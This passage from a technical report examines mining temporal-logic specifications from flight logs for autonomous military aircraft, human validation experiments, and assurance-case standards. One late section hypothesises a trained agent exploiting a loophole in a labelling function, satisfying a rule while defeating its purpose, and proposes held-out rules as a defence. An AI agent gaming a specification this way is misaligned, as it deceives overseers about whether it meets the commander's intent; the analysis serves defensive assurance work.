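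The autopilot logs contained many flights that missed their altitude, and the network logs contained many attacks, but none of the violations led to a repair. Instead, the researchers reinterpreted a result or changed a requirement. The clearest example of a real fault is still the fuel error in Webster and colleagues' pilot program, which they found by writing a property by hand and searching the program itself.

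These reports show that the methods can run on realistic systems, sometimes with surprisingly little data, but not how often they find a fault. Teams have little reason to publish a project in which a miner returned nothing useful, so the published cases are probably more successful than the average attempt. The number of missed faults is also unknown, because neither Ottawa study includes fault detection among its research questions. Webster and colleagues planted one mistake in a system. Researchers could measure the detection rate by planting many different mistakes and counting how many a mined formula catches.

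## Experiments on whether people can validate a specification

Supporters of specification mining know that miners make mistakes, and they count on experts to correct them. Every symbol in a formula has an exact meaning, and a commander can consider one clause at a time, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network. Commanders also know the mission, and they only have to recognise and delete unwanted clauses, which should be easier than writing a formula from scratch. In the air-combat study, for example, Shah and colleagues noticed that a limit on losses shouldn't require the strikers to release their weapons. After an edit, a program can run the new formula on all the old logs and list the verdicts that changed.

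All of this assumes that people can read a formula and work out which behaviour it allows. The few experiments that have tested this assumption have had mostly discouraging results.

### Capture the flag

The most direct test comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Most had little or no background in formal methods, but 13 were familiar with them.

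The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red agents, which never move. Each case showed the starting positions and an STL specification for the plans that blue could follow. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

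Suppose a specification only requires the blue agent to hold the flag within 20 steps and be home within 40. A route around the red agents meets both deadlines and wins, but a route straight through one of them also meets both and loses, so the third answer is correct. One losing route is enough to prove a specification invalid, but the reader must rule out every losing route before answering "valid".

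Siu and colleagues wrote 60 cases and gave each participant a random 30. Each specification had 17 to 49 symbols and appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants first answered practice questions with feedback, and they earned money for each correct answer.

Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect 50%, slightly more than the participants' average.

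The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. That version had no logical symbols, so unfamiliar notation can't be the main difficulty. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in people's ranks.

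The validity of the specification mattered much more. More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed a losing plan. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The scoring slightly overstates how badly participants did on the invalid specifications, because those who answered "no plan can satisfy it" got no credit, even though they would have rejected the specification.

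Participants' confidence was almost useless for detecting their errors, since they were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases. That group is too small to rule out a modest difference, but these data provide no support for relying on an expert's confidence.

### What a wrong approval costs

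A reviewer's tendency to approve specifications is more harmful than a tendency to reject them. If a reviewer approves a bad specification, engineers test the aircraft against it, and those tests can't reveal the error. Wrongly rejecting a good one only means that somebody has to spend time reviewing it again.

Suppose a miner produces 100 specifications, 30 of them bad, and a reviewer approves 80% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. The reviewer passes 56 good specifications and 18 bad ones, so the review only reduces the share of bad specifications from 30% to 24%, and the 18 bad ones now have an expert's approval. A second, independent reviewer with the same error rates would reduce the share to 19%. The improvement would be smaller if both reviewers stop at the first acceptable example, because they will tend to miss the same flaws.

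### Making readers draw examples

A year later, the laboratory tried to make people better at the task. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) borrowed active learning from education, where students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each for a simpler game, in which a blue agent must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red agent.

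One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw routes before they could answer. To answer "valid", they needed three routes that satisfied the specification and won, and to answer "invalid", they needed one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, a monitor rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes |
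| Drew routes, no monitor | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

The people who drew routes spent about twice as long but did not score significantly higher. After Hurley and colleagues excluded participants who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 people. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16 for the group with the monitor, so drawing routes may help somewhat.

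The overall accuracy of 65% is not directly comparable with the 45% of 2023, because this time there were only two possible answers and random guessing gives 50%. If participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 18% of cases in 2023 and 30% in 2024. This model is crude, and the 2024 specifications were also longer, at 43 to 97 symbols.

Drawing three winning routes is poor evidence that a specification is valid, because an invalid specification usually allows winning routes too. In the group without a monitor, people who wrongly approved an invalid specification had often drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rules but had not found a route that followed them and still lost. One participant found a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught. A falsification program similarly searches for failures, and Hurley and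 colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers such borderline cases automatically, though they have not tested this.

The evidence for low accuracy is stronger than the evidence for a bias toward approval, because the bias did not reappear in the 2024 experiment, where valid and invalid specifications were about equally hard to judge. Two of the groups in that experiment had to support either answer with a route, which may have reduced the bias. Alternatively, the three-answer format may have exaggerated the bias in the earlier experiment.

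### Misreadings of temporal logic

Both Lincoln Laboratory experiments required participants to understand the operators, imagine the routes and search for a losing one. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) measured some of these skills separately in *Little Tricky Logic* and traced many errors to the translation from English into LTL. They began the work after two of them heard a robotics talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that nobody in the audience pointed out.

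They first collected questions and typical errors from 90 students on a logic course. They then gave three tasks to 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who thought aloud as they worked. Participants judged whether a short trace satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and translated English into formulas.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
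|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a trace | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The last two rows give the share of wrong answers. The first row counts only answers that Greenman and colleagues linked to a particular misconception, so the actual error rates may be somewhat higher than the row shows.

People in these experiments made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, which supports part of the case for mined specifications. But the formulas were short, and a reader who can translate a formula correctly may still overlook behavior it permits.

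The most common reading error was to take "*p* until *q*" to be true even if *q* never happens. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud made it. In the toy strike mission, readers who make this error would wrongly expect ¬*r* **U** *e* to accept a striker that takes its last weapon home while most of the hostile fighters are still flying. They could approve the ordering clause and be surprised by the monitor's verdict months later.

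When writing formulas, people's most common mistake was leaving out "always", which made a rule apply only to the first moment of a trace when they meant every moment. A miner doesn't make that mistake, but a reader may mentally add the missing "always" and approve a clause that is too weak.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the answers about traces. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every group except one, the traces that violated the formula in one round of the study. That result is consistent with a tendency to say yes, but it is only weak evidence for one.

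They also summarise two older lines of research on Z, a formal language for describing software. Rick Vinter and colleagues gave reasoning problems to computer scientists trained in Z, who often relied on habits from everyday language instead of logic. The participants treated a case as relevant because it used the same words as the rule, and they reasoned informally when a specification referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the kind of training did. Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer got more encouraging results from students taking a specification course, but accuracy fell as the questions moved from recalling symbols to working out consequences. The students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

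### What "interpretable" means

Researchers often give interpretability as a reason to learn temporal-logic formulas. Siu and colleagues searched one large database for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that formal specifications help people understand a system. Three cited supporting social science research, but none of the three used it to design its method. None of the 25 tested its claim on anyone other than its authors. The search doesn't cover the whole field, but if the 25 were a random sample of papers making this claim, we could be 95% confident that at most about 11% of such papers include a test.

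Part of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. Researchers who learn formulas seem to mean that each symbol has a definition and that the formula isn't too long. One learned formula that Siu and colleagues quote contains **G**[470,491] (*z* < 1.69), which requires a height or some other quantity *z* to stay below 1.69 between times 470 and 491. Anyone who knows the notation can read this, but to decide whether it belongs in a requirement, they must also know why the limit is 1.69 and what is special about time 470.

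Siu and colleagues use a stricter test, in which people must foresee whether any permitted behaviour is unacceptable. Mined specifications need reviewers who can do this, because the expert's review is supposed to catch the miner's errors. Many other uses of readable formulas require less. When a monitor rejects a flight, for example, an engineer mainly wants to know which clause failed and when, and a formula provides that. Hurley and colleagues agree that validation is unusually demanding for the reader.

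### Training, games and plain English

If people misread formulas in predictable ways, training could target those errors. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a free website that does this with multiple-choice questions. The website generates wrong answers by changing a formula to match known misconceptions, for instance by deleting an "always", so each wrong choice points to a likely misunderstanding. It then asks more questions about that misunderstanding.

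By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. Prasad and colleagues don't report whether users improved, and they had no comparison group. Most users probably also missed an important part of the lesson, because the tutor explains a general misconception only after five wrong answers. At the average error rate, that takes about 21 questions, but the average user answered nine.

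*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser game about a young wizard. Each spell has a temporal-logic formula as its condition, so players have to read formulas to win. On every turn, the player can switch up to two of four runes on or off, which builds a trace. One spell works only if a certain rune was on two turns ago, two others were on together at some point, and a fourth is on now.

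Bisping and colleagues have not measured how much players learn, though they say this might be worth studying. They argue, plausibly, that anyone who finishes the game must have learned some temporal logic, but this leaves out the people who stop playing. The spells also don't use "until", the operator that caused the most trouble in the reading tests. And a player only has to find one trace that satisfies a formula, a habit that seems to have misled the capture-the-flag participants.

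The capture-the-flag experiment found no significant benefit from translating formulas into English, and automatic translations can be worse than the original formulas. Prasad and colleagues admit that their program's translation of **F**(*n* → **G** *z*), "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", is confusing. Fluent translations can also mislead. "No last release until half of the hostile aircraft are down" sounds as if a striker could comply just by keeping its last weapon. "Half of the hostile aircraft must go down at some point, and the striker must keep its last weapon before then" states both requirements. Writers of such translations should therefore avoid "until", although nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces errors.

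### Labelling flights instead of reading formulas

Another possibility is to show people simulated flights instead of formulas. With Roy and Huang's questioning method, a commander would only have to accept or reject each flight, chosen because it satisfies one candidate formula but not another. This is much closer to a normal debrief than reading LTL is. The method is a form of active learning, in which the program chooses its own training examples.

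The program can also ask ordinary questions, such as whether something required is missing or whether any events happen in the wrong order. If the answer is yes, it asks which events and in what order. A person or a language model then has to translate this second answer into a formula, and Roy and Huang assume the translation is correct.

The teacher was a program, not a person. When any sequence of events was allowed, it labelled an average of about 16 traces, including the initial examples. The number rose with the length of the formula, from about 11 for the shortest to 21 for the longest.

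Wrong answers to the ordinary questions could keep the program from finding the correct formula. When it used a wrong answer to the first, general question to narrow its search, it found the correct formula in only 74 of 100 runs with free sequences, and in 43 of 80 runs where the sequences had to be possible in a given environment. It otherwise succeeded every time. A wrong answer to the more specific follow-up question reduced the number of successful runs with free sequences to 58 of 100. Wrong general answers did no harm when the program used them only to decide which candidates to compare first, so this design seems safer for a human teacher.

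Wrong labels are a bigger problem, since a single one eliminates the correct formula. If a commander has an independent 5% chance of mislabeling each example, the chance of getting all 16 right is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. The real error rate could be higher, since examples on which two plausible rules disagree are likely to be hard to judge. The program would need to repeat some questions or tolerate a few contradictions. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and human users to future work.

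They also tried a faster version that stops after comparing the current formula with only three rivals. Across four ways of choosing the rivals, it ended with the wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs in the environments. Testing each wrong formula on 60 random runs exposed only 3 of the 135, because most differed from the correct formula only in rare situations. A commander who spot-checks a learned formula on ordinary flights could miss an error for the same reason.

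The best evidence from real people still comes from the table-setting study, where the robot's most probable formula was wrong for 11 of the 27 people who taught it. People can provide useful labels, but labels from a short session don't always identify the right rule.

Formula size is also a limit. By Roy and Huang's measure, the toy mission objective has a size of 9, while the longest formula in their tests had a size of 7. A commander could judge survival, the hit and the order of events separately, so that the program learns one short clause at a time, but would then have to judge each flight on one point and ignore the rest.

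### From a grid to a mission commander

A commander reading a short formula about a familiar mission may do much better than 45%. Siu and colleagues do not apply that figure to real operators, who would have more experience with their system and more to lose from a mistake. The grid games also required people to trace routes around obstacles. Air-combat formulas avoid that difficulty because they refer to events such as a hit or a loss.

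The length of the formulas gives less reason for confidence that people can validate them. The mined losses formula has about 19 symbols by a similar count, which is within the range of the 2023 experiment, where length had no significant effect. Its structure is simpler than that of many formulas of the same length, because it is a list of six conditions joined by "and".

The kind of error probably matters more. In the grid games, the typical bad specification lacked a condition, so it allowed a losing plan. A mined formula often has the opposite fault, a spurious clause, which the commander can see on the page. The commander can ask of each clause whether a mission should fail for that reason alone. In the losses formula, three clauses can be rejected by thinking of one strike that is called back and in which everyone lands safely. Missing conditions are harder to notice because they aren't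 on the page. For example, the target formula may accept a hit after the time window has closed. Experts are therefore likely to be better at deleting clauses than at noticing gaps, though none of these experiments compares the two.

Knowing the mission well could also mislead a commander. In the Z studies, specifications about real things encouraged people to reason informally. A commander who believes that a striker should hold its last weapon while the fighters are a threat may read that rule and its unwritten exceptions into ¬*r* **U** *e*, and approve the formula without noticing that it allows no exceptions.

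Researchers could test this directly by asking commanders to find errors in altered mission formulas. They would start with correct formulas, then add a clause to some, remove one from others and reverse an order in the rest. Half of the commanders would read the formulas, and the other half would judge simulated flights on which the correct and altered formulas disagree. About 100 independent judgements of each type of error would give the detection rate to within ten percentage points. Ten commanders judging ten formulas of each type would give a slightly less precise estimate, because answers from the same person are not fully independent.

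## What a mined specification can contribute to an assurance case

The decision to let an autonomous aircraft fly rests on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the aircraft is acceptably safe for a stated use. Every requirement in that argument needs a source and a reason. The source of a mined formula is a set of logs. Whether the logs can also provide the reason depends on how engineers use the formula, even if a commander has approved it.

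### Where air-combat testing stands

In July 2026, an AI agent began flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026), the US military's advanced research agency, reports that a new kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors of a standard fighter without changing the jet's core software. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. The team had first flown the aircraft in June to check the new equipment (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

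DARPA plans to move from one aircraft to several, and from dogfights to combat beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, said many hard questions remain about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in such combat.

The US Air Force is also testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* describes an October 2026 test in which an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical commands, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat. On 26 October, several CCA flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The software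 was Shield AI's Hivemind.

UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* reports that the Air Force has also sent four CCA to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large-force exercise. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) gives December 2026 as the planned date. Drones and crewed fighters are supposed to work together to find, track and identify a threat, assign an aircraft to attack it and complete the attack, with human authorisation where required. Both reports predate the exercise, so they contain no results.

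### What is public about how testers judge behaviour

The most detailed public criteria come from a developer, in Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*. They concern the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 in which AI agents flew the first dogfights against human pilots in 2023. Testers used three kinds of criteria:

- **Limits:** a fight had to stop if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.
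- **Success rates:** the agent had to win more than 90% of the fights it began in an attacking position, and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive.
- **Pilots' judgement:** after each flight, test pilots and engineers discussed whether the agent had made the right decisions at the right time, and whether a pilot could have predicted them.

The limits translate directly into signal temporal logic, as **G** (*altitude* ≥ 10,000) ∧ **G** (*separation* ≥ 1,000). The success rates apply to a set of fights, so no single log can satisfy or violate them. Only the pilots' judgement would require mining, because nobody had written it down in advance. Shield AI also had a target of "near-zero" safety violations, but doesn't quantify it or say how many fights the percentages are based on. The programme manager at the time declined to reveal the results of the dogfights because they were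 classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

Almost nothing is public about what counts as acceptable behaviour in the 2026 tests. Stassis reports that the pilots in the F-16s monitored the agents to ensure that the tests met their objectives, but does not say what the objectives were. Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*, describes completed "test points" but gives no pass criteria. The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres or the simulated combat tasks in the F-22 test. Shield AI's announcement of the formation flight did not include the number or type of aircraft. No public account of these tests appears to mention mined specifications.

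The Air Force wants to make fielding decisions faster. Its operational testers observed CCA flights under a new rapid process during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Their commander said that such exercises let them collect data for these decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Faster decisions make automatic log checking more attractive, but they leave less time for people to review the formulas.

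Researchers in air traffic control have been more open about their criteria. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports a test of two agents under a regulated framework used to assess human trainees. Both agents scored above the minimum in every area, but both need further work on safety, where a single perceived error can severely reduce the grade. The framework's standards came from training people, so they were independent of the agents' behaviour, whereas a formula mined from an agent's own flights could just describe what the agent already does.

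### What the rules require

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon system works as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The X-62A could not supply this evidence on its own because, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it lacks real-world sensors, contested environments and opponents that do not cooperate with the test.

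The directive lists "traceable" among its principles for AI, meaning that the relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. It also makes one senior official responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of a weapon system. For the AI, it has officials develop testable requirements for implementing the department's ethical principles. Turning a principle such as "reliable" into a rule about when to release a weapon still takes a lot of work.

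The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve some systems before formal development and again before fielding. Systems in which people select the targets are exempt from this review, but not from verification and testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for allowing waivers of the senior review and for leaving key terms ambiguous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive therefore does not provide a ready-made specification that a program could check.

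Civil aviation has more detailed rules for software, which military programmes often adopt. The standard DO-178C, published in 2011, requires engineers to keep two-way links between each software requirement, the system requirement it comes from, and the code and tests that implement and check it. If a software requirement does not come from a system requirement, it is a derived requirement, and engineers must justify it and pass it to the people who assess the aircraft's safety. At the two highest of the standard's five levels, someone other than the author must check that the software requirements are accurate, consistent and comply with the system requirements.

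The supplement DO-333 allows engineers to replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof. They have to show that their method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. If they translate an English requirement into a formula, they must also show that the formula is either faithful to the English or stricter. A mined formula has no English original, so an expert has to write down the intended requirement before anyone can make this comparison.

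DO-178C is hard to apply to a neural network because no line of code corresponds to a rule such as "keep the last weapon". Run-time assurance avoids this problem. The ASTM standard F3269 describes an arrangement in which a simple monitor watches a complex function that nobody can fully verify, and switches control to a trusted backup when the aircraft approaches a limit. Engineers then concentrate their assurance work on the monitor, the switch and the backup.

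The X-62A has worked on a similar principle since the 1990s. The Air Current reports that its safety system monitors over 200 limits, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a newer filter on the same aircraft, which blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human flew the aircraft in every test, so the results provide little evidence of how the filter would handle an AI agent's commands.

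The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its second round of guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and opened a consultation on formal specifications in November 2025. The 2024 guidance extends the chain of requirements to the data, so engineers define the system's operating conditions, show that the data cover them, and keep the test data separate from the training data. EASA has no authority over military aircraft, and the guidance leaves reinforcement learning, the method used to train the dogfighting agents, to a later edition.

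| Document | Traceability | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | A separate test office evaluates systems under its oversight; senior officials approve some systems twice |
| DO-178C | Links between system requirements, software requirements, code and tests | At the two highest levels, someone other than the author checks the software requirements |
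| DO-333 | The same links, with formulas as requirements | The same, plus checks of the translation and the proof method |
| ASTM F3269 | The safety assessment determines what the monitor must protect against | Depends on the assurance process for the aircraft |
| EASA guidance | Links from requirements to operating conditions, data and model | A separate verification of the data and the learning |

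Under these rules, a requirement must have a justified place in the system's requirements, and the right people must have checked it. The rules do not exclude a requirement just because a program proposed it.

### A draft for experts to review

A mined formula fits into this process fairly easily as a draft requirement. The reviewer tries to trace every clause to a parent. In the air-combat study's mined formula for losses, only the 25% limit traces to the commander's stated objective. The other five clauses would count as derived requirements, and someone would have to justify or delete each one.

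Reviewers can also follow the links from objectives to clauses, which helps them find missing conditions. A reviewer who starts from the commander's target objective would look for a clause about the time window. The mined formula has no clause that covers the time of the hit, so the reviewer can see the gap without having to imagine a late attack. This is a useful addition to reading the formula, because people find it hard to notice what a formula wrongly permits.

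Traceability helps much less with air superiority, because the parent requirement is vague. Someone could trace almost any clause about enemy losses to "gain and maintain air superiority". The commander would first have to say in plain words what the phrase requires in this mission, ideally before seeing the mined formula, because reading a draft can influence what the reader thinks of. The team could then compare the commander's requirements with the mined clauses and discuss every difference.

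A miner could have drafted one of the rules in Shield AI's account. In early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They recommended limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the opponent, and the engineers added this constraint to the agent's training. The rule might be written **G** (*v* ≤ *c* × *d*), where *v* is the closing speed, *d* is the distance and *c* is a constant. A miner could have estimated a range for *c* from flights that the pilots had accepted or rejected. But the pilots explained the problem in a debrief and supplied the form of the rule, which was probably quicker than collecting enough labelled flights. Mining is more useful when experts can recognise a bad flight but cannot explain what was wrong with it.

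For each clause that is kept after review, the team should record the logs, the people who labelled them, the labelling function, the version of the miner, the parent requirement, and the reviewer's changes and reasons. This would meet the directive's requirement for auditable data sources. Without this record, nobody could later tell whether the 75% threshold for enemy losses came from doctrine or from 24 simulated missions.

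The review also makes it unnecessary to trust the miner. Under DO-178C, engineers have to qualify a tool, or show that it is fit for its purpose, if it replaces a required activity and nobody checks its output. A miner that only proposes drafts doesn't need qualification, since people check everything it produces. Without review, the team would have to qualify the miner, which would be hard because its random search can return different formulas on different runs. The monitor that checks logs against the approved formula is much easier to qualify because it does a small, exactly defined job.

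### A detector of change between software versions

Mined formulas may be most useful for comparing one version of an agent with the next, because agents change quickly. Edwards Air Force Base reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 X-62A flights. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, which would leave no team enough time to examine every consequence of the update by hand.

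A comparison could work as follows:

1. Engineers run the old version on a fixed set of simulated scenarios, and a miner lists formulas that hold in all the logs.
2. They run the new version on the same scenarios, and a monitor checks the logs against these formulas.
3. They mine the new logs too, to find patterns that the old version did not have.
4. An engineer examines each difference and decides whether the update was supposed to cause it.

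A mined formula does not have to express a requirement when it is used to detect changes in behavior after an update. If an aircraft always turned left after a release, but turns right instead following an update meant to affect only the radio, the engineers need to know why. This use also does not require rejected logs, because the goal is not to separate good flights from bad ones.

The comparison still needs some statistical care. Suppose the old version breaks a pattern in 0.5% of runs. The pattern has a 22% chance of holding for 300 runs in a row, so the miner could easily list it as something that always holds. Even if the software had not changed, the pattern would then have a 78% chance of failing at least once in the next 300 runs. Engineers can reduce such false alarms by running the old version again on new scenarios before comparing. The comparison can also miss real changes.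 If an update introduces a new behaviour in one run in a thousand, 300 runs have only a 26% chance of revealing it.

This kind of check fits two requirements in Directive 3000.09. The directive requires monitoring to identify when changes to the design or operating environment call for more testing, and a new senior review if a modified autonomous weapon system differs so substantially from the approved one that it falls outside the scope of the approval. A list of changed patterns can help officials decide whether a new review is needed, but they must judge which differences are substantial. An empty list would not justify skipping the usual tests, because the fixed scenarios may not exercise what changed and the propositions may not record it. The list also omits any fault that both versions share.

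### Evidence of safety in its own right

If a formula is mined from an aircraft's logs, the fact that those logs satisfy it is not evidence that the aircraft is safe. An exact miner that receives only accepted logs returns a formula that holds in all of them, whatever the aircraft did. The logs therefore satisfy the formula with probability 1 whether the aircraft is safe or dangerous, whereas evidence of safety has to be more likely when the aircraft is safe.

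New logs of the same aircraft add only a little to the assurance case. If they also satisfy the formula, they show that the aircraft behaves consistently, but unsafe behavior can be consistent too. Webster and colleagues' pilot program, for example, failed to delete the same fuel reading on every mission. A miner with access to the program's stored data could have reported the leftover reading as a normal pattern, and every later flight would have matched it.

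Having experts label the logs improves the formula, because it then captures their judgement as well as the aircraft's behaviour. But experts mostly judge what they can observe. Britain lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft and its 14 crew over Afghanistan in 2006, after a fuel leak caused a fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An expert labelling those flights would have accepted nearly all of them, and no pattern in the accepted flights would have removed the danger.

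A better arrangement is to mine the formula from flights by human crews, labeled by experts, and then use it to check an autopilot that contributed none of the logs. The autopilot could fail this check, so passing it is evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on the formula's error rates. In the air-combat study, the miner accepted about 11 of the 16 missions that achieved air superiority and 3 of the 8 that did not. At those rates, a pass would multiply the odds that a mission was acceptable by (11/16) ÷ (3/8), or about 1.8, which would raise a prior probability of 50% to 65%. For the target objective, the factor would be 2. Repeated passes on similar missions add less than these factors suggest, because the formula tends to make the same mistakes on them.

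A formula mined from logs may be useful as supporting evidence, but it is far too weak to support a safety claim on its own. Experts can strengthen the evidence by reviewing and correcting the formula. It then becomes a requirement like any other, and its origin in the logs no longer matters much.

### Hazards that no log contains

If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 flights, the chance of finding it in 24 logs is about 0.24%, and even with 1,000 logs it is less than 10%. If the hazard isn't in the logs, the expert has no example of it to reject, so the miner has nothing from which to learn the rule.

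Simulation produces far more flights, but it includes only hazards that someone has modelled. The agents for the X-62A consistently beat human pilots in early simulations that had no rules to stop the agents from overloading the aircraft's structure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the team added limits on structural load before the live dogfights. Logs from the early simulations could have included wins involving manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft. Labelling flights as wins or losses would have given a miner no basis for forbidding such manoeuvres, and the mined specification might have required them if they helped the agent win.

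Engineers therefore look for hazards by analysing the design. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies one such method to a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one of two aircraft in formation. The method examines how each command could cause harm if it is given, if it is not given, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.

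For weapon releases in the toy strike mission, this might produce the following list:

- The striker releases a weapon after the commander has called off the attack.
- The striker fails to release a weapon at a missile site that is about to fire on the escorts.
- The striker releases its last weapon before half of the hostile aircraft are down.
- The striker stops guiding a bomb before it reaches the target.

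Logs A and B contain only the wrong order of release. Engineers could now fill this gap by simulating the other cases, having the commander judge them and adding the logs to the data. The commander's verdicts might also reveal exceptions that the analysts had missed. But the analysis would have found the hazards, and the miner would only have helped to make the rules precise. A team would have to do this analysis anyway, because Directive 3000.09 requires Military Standard 882E for system safety, and that standard is organised around identifying hazards and reducing their risk.

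### New tactics and new aircraft

A mined formula reflects the aircraft, weapons and tactics in its logs. Each of the 24 missions in the air-combat study had 18 friendly aircraft, all representing crewed types. Suppose the Air Force adds eight drones and uses some as decoys or in areas too dangerous for crewed aircraft, two of the uses La Opinión lists for CCA. If the enemy shoots down seven drones and every pilot returns safely, the force has lost 7 of its 26 aircraft, or 27%. The losses formula would reject this mission, although the commander might consider it a success.

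Hand-written requirements also become outdated, and the commander's original limit of 25% would reject the same mission. But the person who wrote that limit can explain whether it was meant to protect pilots or aircraft, and then revise it. The only explanation for a mined threshold is that it fitted the old logs. Mining new logs doesn't solve the problem immediately, because engineers most need a rule for a new tactic when they have the fewest logs of it. The successor programme to the X-62A dogfights plans to study this kind of change, known as concept drift, along with incomplete information and multiple agents.

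Engineers could give every mined formula an expiry condition. Under the directive, a change in algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or enemy countermeasures can already make a new senior review necessary. Engineers could record these five things for each formula and send the formula back to its reviewers when any of them changes. New countermeasures are the hardest to notice because the enemy will try to hide them.

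### An agent that trains on the formula

Error rates measured on ordinary logs no longer apply once an agent trains to satisfy the formula. Suppose 2 of 1,000 candidate agents satisfy a rule through a loophole. A randomly chosen agent is unlikely to be one of them, but if the loophole produces the highest score, training that keeps the best agent will select one. Shield AI's agents completed millions of simulated dogfights a day, and training at this scale could find even a very rare loophole.

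The loophole may be in the labelling function rather than the formula. Suppose the function counts a fighter as "down" when it turns for home. An agent could learn to scare off half the hostile fighters with a feint, release its last weapon, and then face them again when they return. Its trace would satisfy ¬*r* **U** *e*, but the commander would still see the order of events that the rule was supposed to prevent.

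One defence is to keep some rules out of training. Engineers could train the agent on one set of rules, and a separate team could test it on others and on flights that pilots judge directly. This works only if the developers do not use the results to choose between versions. If they submit 50 versions and keep the one that passes, they have in effect trained on the hidden rules too. Pilots' debriefs are harder to exploit because pilots can raise problems that nobody had thought to measure, as they did with the agent's closing speed.

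### An assurance argument for the toy mission

Suppose a team wants to fly an autopilot in an exercise with simulated weapons and a pilot on board. The main claim in its assurance case might be that the autopilot will not use its weapons in a way that the mission commander finds unacceptable. Five supporting claims could lead to that conclusion:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Place for a mined formula |
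|---|---|---|
| The rule expresses what the commander wants | Written intent, hazard analysis, independent review | As a draft, until the reviewers approve or reject it |
| The trace describes what happened | Comparison of the autopilot's data with the test range's own tracking | None |
| The autopilot follows the rule | Model checking, random runs, searches for violations | Only after approval, as the requirement to check |
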